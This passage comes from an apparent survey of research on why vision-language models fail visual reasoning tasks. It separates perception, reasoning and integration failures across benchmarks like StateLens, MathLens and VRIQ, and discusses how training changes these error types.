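Hiding the question during the first call reduces this risk but makes the description more likely to omit something important. A model describing a street scene may not mention the number on a bus, even if it can read the number. Weng and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking for category and location, the two properties their questions test. For arbitrary photographs, an evaluator wouldn't know which properties to request without looking at the questions.

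A free description is also hard to score. If a model writes "a ring with an –OH group attached", someone has to decide whether this is accurate and detailed enough for the question. Without that score, when the model fails both the full task and the pipeline, we can't tell whether it described the image badly or reasoned badly from a good description.

Prism's separate reasoner could help with these cases. If a much stronger language model answers correctly from the same description, the description probably contained enough information and the first model's reasoning failed. If the stronger model also fails, the description is probably missing something. The stronger model might still answer correctly by guessing or using outside knowledge, so the evaluator should run the blind baseline on it too.

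### Facts written by people

Evaluators can score a model's description against a human annotation, but annotators can include more than the image shows. A biology question in *DISSECT* includes a diagram of the female reproductive system and asks which hormone is responsible for ovulation and what happens to part B, the uterus, if fertilisation doesn't occur. The expert annotation explains that a surge of luteinising hormone triggers ovulation and that the uterine lining sheds without fertilisation. A model that first answers incorrectly but succeeds with this annotation may have lacked biological knowledge rather than perception. Kukreja and colleagues would still classify its original error as perceptual.

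Their guidelines require annotators to leave out anything that requires domain reasoning, and a second annotator checked every annotation. If the published example is typical, these precautions were not enough. They also say they removed questions that people could solve without the image, but the text of their chemistry example, an electrolysis calculation, already gives every number needed.

Chung and colleagues originally called their set of 107 problems from outside geometry MathLens-General, and now call it MathLens-NS (for "non-symbolic"). To build it, they took multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash try each one eight times in three settings. They kept a question only if the model:

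- did no better than chance without the image;
- did worse than chance with the image but with its reasoning turned off; and
- answered correctly at least once with the image and reasoning.

Gemini then drafted a description of each image. People removed invented details, added missing ones and arranged the result like a scene graph. Software turned each fact into a probe, producing about eight probes per problem.

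The results were less stable than in geometry. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of subjects, but the small number of problems probably contributes. If a model makes a certain type of error on 20% of the problems, the margin of error is about 8 points with 107 problems, compared with 3 points with the 926 in MathLens. Differences of a few points between models on the smaller set could easily be due to chance.

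The selection also limits what the set can show. Since the annotators dropped problems whose facts they couldn't list completely, the images they kept are the ones most like diagrams in this respect. (The human-written ChartQA questions that Wang and colleagues annotated went through a similar selection, and VRIQ also relies on probes made by people.)

An alternative is to write the question from an existing description, so that the description is certain to cover it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, had a language model write questions and answers from the detailed captions of 15,000 images. They then kept the questions that vision-language models answered wrongly from the image but correctly from the caption.

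The approach resembles StateLens, where the facts also come before the question, and it works for photographs because nobody has to list everything in the image. Wu and colleagues say the questions they kept are difficult because of poor perception, not poor reasoning, but their filter doesn't test perception. It would also keep a question that a model failed even though it could report the needed detail separately. Such failures are probably uncommon here, because each question asks for a visual detail or a simple spatial relation. They would be a bigger problem with questions that take several steps.

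### Judging the written reasoning

The quickest substitute is to have another model read the written reasoning and judge what went wrong. This requires no extra tests of the model being evaluated. When Wu and colleagues did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of visual mathematics questions, it attributed 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to perception.

They checked 40 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 33 (82.5%). They consider this reliable, but it leaves a lot of room for error. The following estimates assume that the 40 decisions were about wrong answers, which the paper doesn't specify, and that the human labels are correct. If the judge had wrongly blamed perception in every disputed case, the true share of perception errors would be 86.9 − 17.5 = 69.4%. If as many of the disputes as possible were perception errors that the judge missed, it would be 95.6%. The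 small sample adds uncertainty. To narrow the range, an evaluator would have to report how often the judge misses perception errors and how often it wrongly blames perception.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, tested how well models identify types of error. They took questions from existing benchmarks and had GPT-5 write a plausible chain of reasoning for each, with exactly one error. The error could be in visual perception, reasoning, understanding the question or applying outside knowledge. A model acting as judge sees the image, the question and the chain, and must name the type of error. In a harder version, it may also answer that there is no error.

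| Judge | Told there is an error | May answer "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 18.1% |
| Human experts | 76.2% to 89.5% | Not reported |

Even the best model mislabeled a third of the errors. Because 44.1% of the chains contain a knowledge error, a judge that always chose that label would do better than Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models may score higher, and deciding only whether an error is perceptual should be easier than choosing among four types.

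Real reasoning, though, is probably harder to label than these chains. Twenty experts reviewed an initial 10,000 chains, and 1,997 remained after that review and a further quality screen. The experts removed any chain whose error could plausibly belong to more than one category. A model's actual mistakes aren't filtered this way, and one chain may contain several. *MMErroR* also has no correct chains, so it can't be used to measure how often a judge finds a mistake in sound reasoning.

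A judge's labels are probably least reliable on the questions it finds difficult. For each model, Shi and colleagues took 200 chains it had labeled correctly and 200 it had labeled incorrectly, then asked it the original questions. GPT-5.2 answered 87.0% of the first group correctly and 71.5% of the second. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the figures were 85.5% and 74.5%.

Correct error labels can help repair answers. On another 200 questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 81.0% unaided and 82.5% when given the faulty chain. Its score rose to 84.0% when it was also told which step was wrong, and to 90.5% when it was instead told the type of error.

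But even a perfect judge of written reasoning could disagree with the three-test method. Model 3 might write "bar B is 50" while adding the two bars, although it reads the bar as 52 when asked only for its height. A judge would call this a perception error, but the three tests would classify it as an integration failure, a category that *MMErroR* doesn't have. Before using the judge on photographs, an evaluator could measure how often the two methods disagree by running it on MathLens answers and comparing its labels with the test results. MathLens is suitable for this because models write out their reasoning and every fact has a probe.

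## Where do models fail most, and why do studies disagree?

Studies disagree about which failure is most common. On the StateLens charts, integration failures are the largest group of errors for all five models. Two studies of visual puzzles instead attribute more than half of all errors to perception. Differences in the images, the tests and the labelling rules explain much of the disagreement.

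### Studies that find mostly integration failures

Wang and colleagues applied the same three tests and scoring rules to charts and to CLEVR's rendered scenes. This table shows the share of failures due to perception, calculated from their published counts and accuracies. Where those figures don't determine an exact share, the table gives a range. The remaining failures are due to reasoning.

| Questions | Model | Extraction accuracy | Perception share of errors | Integration share of errors |
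|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | InternVL | 90.3% | 18–24% | 75.6% |
| Charts | Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 26–28% | 72.4% |
| Charts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 37% | 40.2% |
| Charts | MiniCPM | 77.2% | 39–43% | 56.5% |
| Charts | Molmo | 75.5% | 32% | 65.5% |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 49% | 46.1% |
| CLEVR | Molmo | 20.9% | 82% | 17.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the lowest integration share on charts partly because it reasons worse than the others. It failed 13.2% of the text-only controls, and no other model failed more than 5.7%.

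*Compose and Fuse*, the study that found little benefit from adding images to text on IsoBench, also attributes failures to integration. Its main experiments use small logic puzzles. From the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", a model should conclude that Bob is purple. The rules are always in text, but a fact can appear as a sentence, as synthetic speech or as a diagram that links a name to an attribute. The researchers tested four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 four-option questions per condition.

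In the "complementary" condition, a rule requires three facts, for example that a person is friendly, purple and red. The researchers put either all three facts in one medium or one fact in each medium.

| Model | All in diagrams | All in speech | All in text | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni | 50.5% | 59.4% | 87.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 87.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| MiniCPM-o | 74.8% | 89.3% | 92.4% | 48.8% |
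| Phi-4 Multimodal | 80.0% | 82.2% | 99.6% | 79.1% |
| Average | 73.2% | 82.4% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

Trouble with diagrams or speech alone can't explain the 52.0%, because a question with one fact in each medium has fewer diagrams to misread than a question with three. Suppose a model handles each fact correctly with probability *v* in a diagram, *a* in speech and *t* in text, and that its mistakes are independent. Its accuracies in the first three conditions are then *v*³, *a*³ and *t*³, and its accuracy with one fact in each medium is *v* × *a* × *t*. For the average scores, the predicted accuracy is the cube root of 0.732 × 0.824 × 0.946, or about 83%. Results varied widely between models, though. Phi-4 scored 79.1% against a prediction of about 87%, while Baichuan-Omni was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

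This is also a different kind of integration from the one StateLens measures. When all the facts are in diagrams, a model has to read an image and apply a rule to what it read, and the four models did this correctly 73.2% of the time. The further drop to 52.0% comes from having to gather facts across three media, which adding two bars on one chart doesn't require.

Another experiment in *Compose and Fuse* is closer to the three-test method. It put the fact that decides the answer in one medium and distractors in the others. The four models averaged 70.3% in this condition, compared with 94.5% when all the facts, including the distractors, were in text. The researchers then gave three of the models a recognition test, which required identifying the facts but not reasoning from them, and their scores were nearly perfect.

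If recognition were perfect and all the tests used the same questions, the averages would give informative lower bounds on integration failures: 27.2% of all questions for Baichuan-Omni, 20.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 12.5% for MiniCPM-o. Each percentage point of recognition error lowers these bounds by one point. Prompting the models to extract all the facts first and then reason over them also raised accuracy substantially for all three. The researchers call this integration problem a task-composition bottleneck.

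They suspected that the models also weighed the media badly, and tried to correct this by changing the attention temperature in Qwen2.5-Omni. A model computes a score *s* for each token it could draw on and turns the scores into attention weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*).

A higher temperature *T* spreads attention more evenly across tokens. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the weight at the normal setting of *T* = 1, 75% at *T* = 1.8, and 99% at *T* = 0.4. Raising the temperature in the first four layers of the language model improved accuracy, but changing it in middle or late layers had little effect.

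The paper concludes that the model combines the media in a biased way early on. But spreading attention more evenly could also help a model read a diagram it would otherwise neglect, which would fix a perception failure. The experiment used only one model, so it is weaker evidence than the two-step prompt.

### Studies that find mostly perception failures

Wang, Huang and colleagues attributed about 80% of failures on ARC-style puzzles to perception. They divided each puzzle into four steps: perceive the examples, infer the rule, perceive the test image, and apply the rule. They then labelled errors by the earliest step that went wrong, using 50 tasks each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO, in which a model must work out what concept one group of line drawings shares and another lacks.

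The table combines their two perception steps. In the last two columns, the model also had its own descriptions of the images.

| Puzzles | Model | Errors from images | Due to perception | Errors with own descriptions | Due to perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 37 | 24 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 38 | 32 | 27 | 13 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Total | | 120 | 103 (86%) | 96 | 62 (65%) |

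The descriptions cut perception errors by 41 but total errors by only 24, because reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34. Wang, Huang and colleagues note that many perception errors turned into reasoning errors. Most likely, the models would have reasoned badly about these puzzles anyway, but the earliest-step rule had kept those errors from being counted. The longer input may also have made some puzzles harder to reason about, as the researchers acknowledge. When LLaVA-1.5 worked from GPT-4o's descriptions of the ACRE images, it made nine errors on 50 tasks, all in reasoning.

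The first version of *VRIQ*, from February 2026, tested perception with separate probes instead of judging the models' descriptions. It has 1,500 puzzles like those in IQ tests, two thirds of them abstract and the rest with everyday objects. For each puzzle, people wrote perception probes, such as "How many red circles are shown?", and a reasoning probe in which the model gets the needed facts as text and has to apply the same rule.

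The researchers classified failures on the abstract puzzles for five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On average, 55.8% of a model's failures involved only perception probes, 1.1% involved only the reasoning probe, and 43.1% involved both. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/55, which implies 55 failures per model. By that count, 153 failures were perception only, three were reasoning only and 118 were both. One failure of a Qwen2.5-VL-3B model has no label.

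*VRIQ* concludes that the bottleneck is almost entirely perceptual, and explains most failures labelled as both perception and reasoning as misreadings that cause reasoning mistakes. But a reasoning probe supplies the facts in text, so a misread image can't make a model fail it. If the labels follow the probe results, models failed to apply the rule to correct facts in 44% of cases (121 of 274), which is a substantial reasoning problem.

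The full-task results are also close to chance. The models averaged 27.5% on the abstract puzzles, where random guessing would score 25% and people scored 90.4%. A model that guessed on every puzzle would get about three quarters wrong, whatever it could read or work out. So for models near this level, the breakdown mostly describes which probes they fail, not why they got particular puzzles wrong.

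OpenAI's o3 did much better, scoring 50.2% on the abstract puzzles and 68% on those involving rotated figures. It could crop, enlarge and rotate the images, which the researchers see as further evidence that poor perception limited the other models. But o3 was also built for reasoning and could run Python code. Testing o3 without these tools would have shown how much they contributed.

### Reading the board and knowing the rules

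Board games offer another way to separate the causes of failure, because their rules are explicit. *Seeing Without Understanding*, presented at ICML 2026, separately tested whether models could read a board, apply the rules and think ahead, and found problems with all three.

When models misread a board, they tended to shift neighbouring pieces in the same direction. A model that makes this mistake can name every piece correctly but put several on the wrong squares, so it would pass probes of which pieces are present and fail probes of where they are. Its mistakes would also be concentrated on certain boards, so multiplying the accuracies of separate probes would underestimate how often it reads an entire board correctly.

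Even when models read the board perfectly, they failed to apply the rules correctly. They were much better at checking whether a completed move had been legal than at predicting whether a future move was possible. Neither stronger models nor step-by-step instructions fixed these problems. Poor perception therefore can't explain all the failures. To attribute the rest to reasoning, a study would have to show that the models also fail when given the same position as text.

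*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) uses a design that could help here, testing models on identical boards under standard and reversed rules. In Reversi, for example, the player with more pieces normally wins, but under the reversed rule the player with fewer wins. Because the image doesn't change, a difference in accuracy can't come from one board being harder to read. The benchmark also presents each board as text characters and includes questions that ask only who has more pieces, without mentioning winning.

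### Why the results differ

How well models can read the images explains much of the disagreement. A model can have an integration failure only on a question where it passes the perception test, so hard images leave few questions where one can occur. StateLens shows this within a single study. Molmo's extraction accuracy fell from 75.5% on charts to 20.9% on CLEVR, and its integration share fell from 65.5% to 17.7%. Its integration failure *rate* was higher on CLEVR, so the lower share doesn't mean it combined perception and reasoning better there.

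The puzzle studies used images that their models read badly. In *VRIQ*, the models failed 73.8% of probes about counts, 60.2% about shapes and 58.2% about positions. If these failures were independent, a model given one probe of each kind would pass all three only about 4% of the time (0.262 × 0.398 × 0.418). *Compose and Fuse*, by contrast, used diagrams so simple that its models recognized them almost perfectly.

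Requiring more facts can increase either perception failures or integration failures. Each additional fact is another chance to misread something. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's integration share fell from 40.2% on charts with two values to 9.2% on the arithmetic questions with three, although the calculations were also harder. In *Compose and Fuse*, where reading was easy, additional facts seem to have made integration harder. Average accuracy was 70.3% when one fact decided the answer and 52.0% when three facts in different media did, while accuracy with everything in text was about the same in both cases.

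The ban on written steps probably accounts for part of the StateLens result. But it can't explain the whole disagreement, because *Compose and Fuse* encouraged brief step-by-step reasoning and still found a large gap.

The results also depend on who assigns the labels. In the ARC-style study, at least 41 of the 103 errors that people labelled as perception lost that label once the models had their own descriptions. Overall, the descriptions reduced the number of wrong answers by 24, a fifth of the original 120. Many of those 24 would probably count as integration failures under the three-test method, although the models may have got some right by luck.

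*VisRes Bench* (2025), a set of visual reasoning tasks built from natural images, shows how researchers can label similar evidence differently. The models tested reasoned well from symbolic text descriptions but not from the images. The paper attributes the failure to the step of turning what the model sees into symbols. Under StateLens's definitions, this would be an integration failure if the model could write those symbols down when asked.

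How double failures are counted has a large effect on how dominant perception looks. The StateLens rule counts every double failure as a perception failure. Applying it to *VRIQ* would raise the perception share from 56% to 99% (271 of 274). Counting double failures as reasoning failures instead would leave perception at 56% and raise reasoning from 1% to 44%. The choice matters much less on the StateLens charts, where double failures are rare.

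However, this choice only moves errors between perception and reasoning, so it can't explain why the puzzle studies report no integration failures. They report none because neither study has a category for them. The four steps in the ARC-style study are all perception or reasoning, and *VRIQ* has no label for a model that passes every probe but fails the puzzle. The one unlabelled failure in *VRIQ* may be such a case. Even if it is, adding the category would barely change *VRIQ*'s results, because its models rarely passed all the perception probes, but it could change the ARC-style results considerably.

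### Stronger and newer models

Most of these breakdowns are for small open models or for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Chung and colleagues also tested larger models from 2025 on MathLens. The last column, calculated from the models' accuracies, gives the smallest possible share of each model's diagram errors that were on problems it solved from the text description.

| Model | Text description | Diagram | Errors on problems solved from text |
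|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9% | 33.2% | At least 9% |
| o3 | 74.5% | 61.4% | At least 34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 84.1% | 64.4% | At least 55% |

Claude 4 Sonnet got 35.6% of the diagram questions wrong but only 15.9% of the text versions. At least 19.7 of the 35.6 points must therefore be perception or integration failures. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning failures could account for up to 91% of the errors. So as models get better at geometry in text, a larger share of their remaining errors must come from reading the diagram or using what they read.

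These averages don't show how many of those errors come from perception and how many from integration. *DISSECT* found almost no net gain when Claude Sonnet 4 worked from its own descriptions of chemistry and biology images. If the same held for geometry, most of the model's loss on diagrams would probably come from misreading them, since the text version corrects misreadings and the model's own description doesn't. But the subjects and the amount of reasoning the model could do before answering both differed.

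*AtariBench* (November 2026) tested more recent models on Atari games: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model judged what went wrong in 106 failures.

| Judged cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and trajectory prediction | 41 | 38.7% |
| Decision and control | 27 | 25.5% |
| Spatial relations | 19 | 17.9% |
| Visual perception | 15 | 14.2% |
| Exploration | 3 | 2.8% |
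| Understanding the task or rules | 1 | 0.9% |

Perception's share of the errors here depends on how the categories are defined. It is 14% if perception covers only errors such as mistaking the player's own aircraft for an enemy, but 32% if it also covers judging where objects are relative to each other, as it does in *VRIQ*. Some of the decision and control errors resemble integration failures, because the model stated a plausible plan and then didn't carry it out. But the judge had no separate tests of what each model could read or work out in isolation.

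Nobody seems to have published a three-test breakdown for models released in the second half of 2026. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, but their error breakdown pools 24 models. If newer models read simple charts almost perfectly, integration failures could make up most of their remaining errors on tests like StateLens, even if such failures were rare. A study of these models would therefore need to report how often integration fails as well as its share of all errors.

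## What does training change, and does it repair integration?

A drop in a model's errors after training does not by itself show which kind of failure the training repaired. Developers mainly use two methods after a model's initial training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses and rewards the good ones, usually those with the right final answer.

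### Geometry before and after training

Chung and colleagues used MathLens to compare open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with the model each started from. Six of the seven families started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they share a baseline. In the table, consistency is how often a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, to two versions of the same diagram.

| Model | Training so far | Text description | Redrawn diagram | Consistency |
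|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Baseline | 38.9% | 33.2% | 31.0% |
| VL-Rethinker | Reinforcement learning | 41.1% | 35.7% | 37.3% |
| ShareVL-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 42.1% | 35.4% | 41.3% |
| R1-OneVision | Fine-tuning with images | 36.7% | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| R1-OneVision | Then reinforcement learning | 35.9% | 32.0% | 28.5% |
| Vision-R1 | Fine-tuning with images | 35.2% | 26.8% | 21.1% |
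| Vision-R1 | Then reinforcement learning | 48.6% | 36.0% | 39.4% |
| Revisual-R1 | Fine-tuning on text | 62.3% | 39.2% | 41.0% |
| Revisual-R1 | Then reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| OVR | Fine-tuning on text | 66.2% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| OVR | Then reinforcement learning | 70.4% | 43.7% | 49.9% |

Fine-tuning on text raised OVR's score by 27.3 points with text descriptions but by only 5.5 points with diagrams. Afterwards, OVR solved at least 27.5% of the problems when given the text but failed the same problems when given the diagram, compared with at least 5.7% for the baseline.

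Chung and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception when it follows strong training on text. Revisual-R1 fits this conclusion well, since reinforcement learning added 6.6 points on diagrams and only 1.5 on text. OVR fits it less well because it gained 5.0 points on diagrams and 4.2 on text.

Fine-tuning with images made both models worse on the redrawn diagrams. The cause may be the quality of the examples rather than the images. Vision-R1's training examples average 822 tokens of reasoning, compared with 8,208 in DeepMath, a text-only collection of harder problems. More generally, these are finished models that differ in data and settings as well as training method, and Chung and colleagues say the differences can't be attributed to the method alone.

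After fine-tuning with images, Vision-R1 scored only 0.4 points below the baseline on the published textbook diagrams, but 6.4 points below it on the redrawn ones. A developer who tested only on the textbook diagrams would have missed most of the loss.

Reinforcement learning made every family more consistent. Some of this gain follows from higher accuracy, because two right answers to the same problem always agree. ShareVL-R1's consistency rose by 10.3 points while its average accuracy over the eight diagrams rose by only about 4. These figures don't show whether the extra agreement came from right answers or wrong ones, so a more consistent model isn't necessarily much better at reading diagrams.

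### Better probe scores without more pictures

All the training methods except fine-tuning with images improved overall accuracy on the perception probes, where chance is 50%. The gains were uneven, as OVR's results show.

| What the probe asks about | Baseline | After fine-tuning on text | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | 49.0% | 79.8% | 76.9% |
| Size of an angle | 68.1% | 86.0% | 89.0% |
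| Points on one circle | 65.6% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Points on one line | 59.5% | 61.0% | 66.9% |
| Equal lengths | 57.4% | 57.4% | 50.0% |

The first stage used no images, yet it accounts for most of the gain on angles and all of the gain on parallel lines. Neither stage helped with equal lengths, although a model can learn to read the marks that indicate them. GLM-4.1V, the one family with a different starting model, rose from 57.4% to 82.4% after reinforcement learning.

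Chung and colleagues proposed that text-trained models recheck their first impressions. To test this, they counted how often two of these models wrote "Wait," or "But wait," in their probe responses. The models wrote these phrases more often on probes they had got wrong before training and right afterwards than on probes they had got right both times.

The pattern fits the explanation that reflection corrects misreadings, but it would also appear if models reflect more on hard questions. Probes that the original model failed are probably harder than those it passed. A better test would compare the corrected probes with those the model still got wrong after training. If reflection corrects misreadings, reflection markers should be more common on the corrected probes.

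### A category that grows when a model improves

After training, integration errors made up a growing share of the remaining MathLens errors. Chung and colleagues suggest that training often turns perception and reasoning errors into integration errors instead of removing them.

But integration's share of errors can rise just because other errors disappear, as the earlier example of improved arithmetic showed. The number of integration failures can rise too, even if the model is no worse at integration. Before training, a model may fail a problem for several reasons at once, and the tests record only the misreading or the bad reasoning. If training fixes those two faults, the model passes both separate tests, and any difficulty it already had in combining perception and reasoning now counts as an integration failure.

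A made-up example with 100 problems shows how large the effect can be. In all three columns, the model gets 75% of the problems wrong among those where it fails at least one separate test.

| | Before training | After, combining unchanged | After, combining improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems passing both separate tests | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Integration failures | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Other errors | 60 | 30 | 30 |
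| Integration share of errors | 9% | 38% | 29% |
| Integration failure rate | 30% | 30% | 20% |

In the last column, the model is better at combining perception and reasoning than before, but its integration failures have doubled in number and their share of its errors has tripled. So an increase in their number or share doesn't show that training made integration worse or left it unchanged.

Settling this would require comparing the integration failure rate among jointly solvable problems before and after training. MathLens doesn't report that rate, and its category totals aren't enough to calculate it because they don't show how many of the correct answers were on jointly solvable problems.

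Even the rate is hard to compare before and after training, because the problems where the model passes both separate tests only after training are probably harder than those where it already passed both. An evaluator could control for this by calculating the rate only on problems where the model passed both tests before *and* after training. If the rate fell on that fixed set, training would have improved integration, unless the drop was due to luck.

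### Six ways to train on the same questions

The StateLens experiments come closer to isolating what repairs integration. Wang and colleagues trained each model in six ways on the same questions, in the same order and with the same settings, so that only the requested response differed. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They added these matrices only to the language layers, so the image encoder did not change.

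The table shows what each version learned to write for the sum of bars A and B, and two models' accuracy on the 1,077 chart questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.5% and Molmo 58.0%.

| Training target | Response | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 89 | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| Placeholder first | X, then 89 | 85.2% | 75.9% |
| Facts after the answer | 89, then 37 and 52 | 84.9% | 80.4% |
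| Facts first, as a list | 37 and 52, then 89 | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Facts first, as a sentence | A sentence giving 37 and 52, then 89 | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| Facts and derivation | The sentence, "37 + 52 = 89", then 89 | 92.5% | 90.8% |

The placeholder control tests whether a model benefits merely from writing something before it answers. Apparently it doesn't, since the placeholder gained at most 0.08 points over answer-only training in any of the ten comparisons. But the placeholder was only an X, so the control doesn't completely rule out a benefit from the few extra tokens in a list of values.

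Putting the facts after the answer tests whether the gain comes just from practice at reporting the values, which could teach a model to read charts better. The model gets the same practice but has to answer before writing the values. On the charts, listing the facts first beat the better of the two controls by 6.0 to 11.9 points across the five models. With three random seeds for four of the models, the advantage over each control was still at least 5.9 points. So the gain depends on having the facts written down when the model answers.

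Wang and colleagues also followed the questions that were integration failures before training. The table compares two of the targets on the charts and shows how many answers were right before training and wrong afterwards.

| Model | Original integration failures | Repaired, answer only | Repaired, facts first (list) | Right answers spoiled, answer only | Right answers spoiled, facts first (list) |
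|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 158 | 77.8% | 94.9% | 26 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 268 | 82.5% | 99.6% | 19 | 3 |
| Molmo | 296 | 71.3% | 97.0% | 48 | 5 |
| InternVL | 272 | 80.9% | 97.8% | 20 | 6 |
| MiniCPM | 234 | 58.5% | 90.2% | 43 | 20 |

Across the charts and the harder Mixture questions, training on the three targets that put facts first repaired 90.2 to 99.6% of the original integration failures. But answer-only training, which involves no written facts, repaired 58.5 to 88.9%, so practice at answering directly was enough to fix most of them.

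Luck alone could produce a high repair rate. In the earlier example of a system that makes only chance errors, asking again would repair 81% of its integration failures but also spoil 19% of its right answers. Answer-only training repaired a similar share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's integration failures but spoiled less than 4% of its right answers on the charts. Chance can't explain that difference, so the training must have helped.

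Answer-only training helped even more on CLEVR, which has about 16 times as many training questions as the chart set. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 37.5% to 93.7% and repaired 95.3% of its integration failures. Training it to write the facts first repaired only slightly more, 96.8%. For Molmo, the two repair rates were 93.9% and 95.9%. These failures evidently didn't come from a permanent limit in how the models connect images to language. But the training and test questions used the same templates, so the results don't show that the models would do better on other kinds of question.

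It is also doubtful whether writing the facts first repairs integration in the strict sense, because the model does not have to combine the two steps internally, just as in the two-call pipeline.

Training also improved the separate steps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B extracted the right values for 81.1% of the chart questions before training, and wrote the right values for 89.3% after it was trained to list the facts first. Before training, it solved 86.8% of the questions when given the true values. After training, it answered correctly 99.3% of the time (955 of 962) when it had written the right values. These gains help explain why the trained model scored 16.9 points more than the two-call pipeline. Wang and colleagues report what happened to the old failures, but they do not report a new three-test breakdown of the trained models, so the integration failure rate after training is unknown.

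Adding a derivation helped mainly with arithmetic on three chart values, where it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 68.4% with a sentence of facts to 83.5%, and Molmo's from 68.7% to 82.8%. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed the facts without a derivation, it wrote all three values correctly on 245 questions but still answered 48 of them wrong, so it was making errors in the calculation. Across all the Mixture questions, the derivation gave it a net gain of 58 correct answers over the list of facts. Of these, 45 came from errors that weren't integration failures, so derivations seem to have mostly repaired other kinds of error.

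Wang and colleagues also tried to get the benefits of written reasoning without the new mistakes it introduces. Their method, Parallax, trains a selector to choose between the model's direct and written-reasoning answers when they differ, without changing either answer. On the original ChartQA questions, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.7% to 91.4%, correcting 125 wrong answers and making six correct ones wrong.

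The selector saw the image, the question and both answers, along with a label showing which answer came from written reasoning. It still reached 90.3% without the image. Reversing the labels reduced the number of corrections to 16. The selector must therefore have relied heavily on where an answer came from, and checking the chart added comparatively little. Parallax is useful for picking answers, but its success doesn't show that the model learned to combine perception and reasoning.

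### Perception and reasoning in separate stages

If perception and reasoning can fail separately, it may help to train them separately. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in three stages. The first trained perception with questions made from image captions, the second used mathematics problems in text, and the third used visual problems that require several steps of reasoning. They compared this with merged training, which mixes all three sets for the same total of 930 training steps.

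The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 45.2% |
| Merged | 40.7% | 49.6% |
| Perception, text, visual reasoning | 42.3% | 51.1% |
| Text, perception, visual reasoning | 42.9% | 50.8% |
| Visual reasoning, text, perception | 37.7% | 50.0% |

Staged training beat merged training by about 1.5 points for both models. But Wu and colleagues trained the image encoder in the staged runs and froze it in the merged ones, so the advantage could come from the encoder rather than the stages. Qwen3-VL-8B also did slightly better with the stages in reverse order than with merged training, which suggests that a good order isn't the main reason for the gain.

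The comparison between orders is fairer, because the encoder was trainable in all the staged runs. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model should learn perception before visual reasoning. The evidence is strong for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost 4.6 points when the order was reversed, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 1.1. Some of the loss may also depend on which stage comes last, since a model that finishes with short questions about visual details may lose some of its skill at mathematics.

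The evidence that staging reduces perception errors is also weak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, found perception errors in 857 of the original Qwen3-VL-8B's 3,044 responses, 805 after merged training and 781 after staged training. The difference between the last two is 0.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error expected for two independent samples of that size. The judge's mistakes add to the uncertainty.

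The staged model did reason more briefly, averaging 445 tokens on the validation questions, 20.8% fewer than the merged model's 562. On the four mathematics benchmarks, its responses were 6.6 to 12.6% shorter. Wu and colleagues attribute this to better perception, since a model that reads the diagram correctly doesn't have to keep checking it.

Supervised fine-tuning on captions for the perception stage gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a visual mathematics average of 37.0%, compared with 42.3% for reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the two methods were practically equal, at 51.08% and 51.10%. None of these experiments measured integration.

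### Longer reasoning and the image

Reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason at length, but too much reasoning can lower accuracy. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* tested this by stopping three trained models partway through their reasoning and asking for an answer. Accuracy rose at first as the models reasoned longer, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2 points below its peak.

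Of the errors Vision-R1 made after reasoning in full, GPT-5 attributed 55.2% to perception and 33.1% to logic. An error counted as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. The paper reports the recoverable portion of perception errors as 32.35%, but also describes most perception errors as recoverable. The figure is therefore probably a share of all errors, which would be 59% of perception errors.

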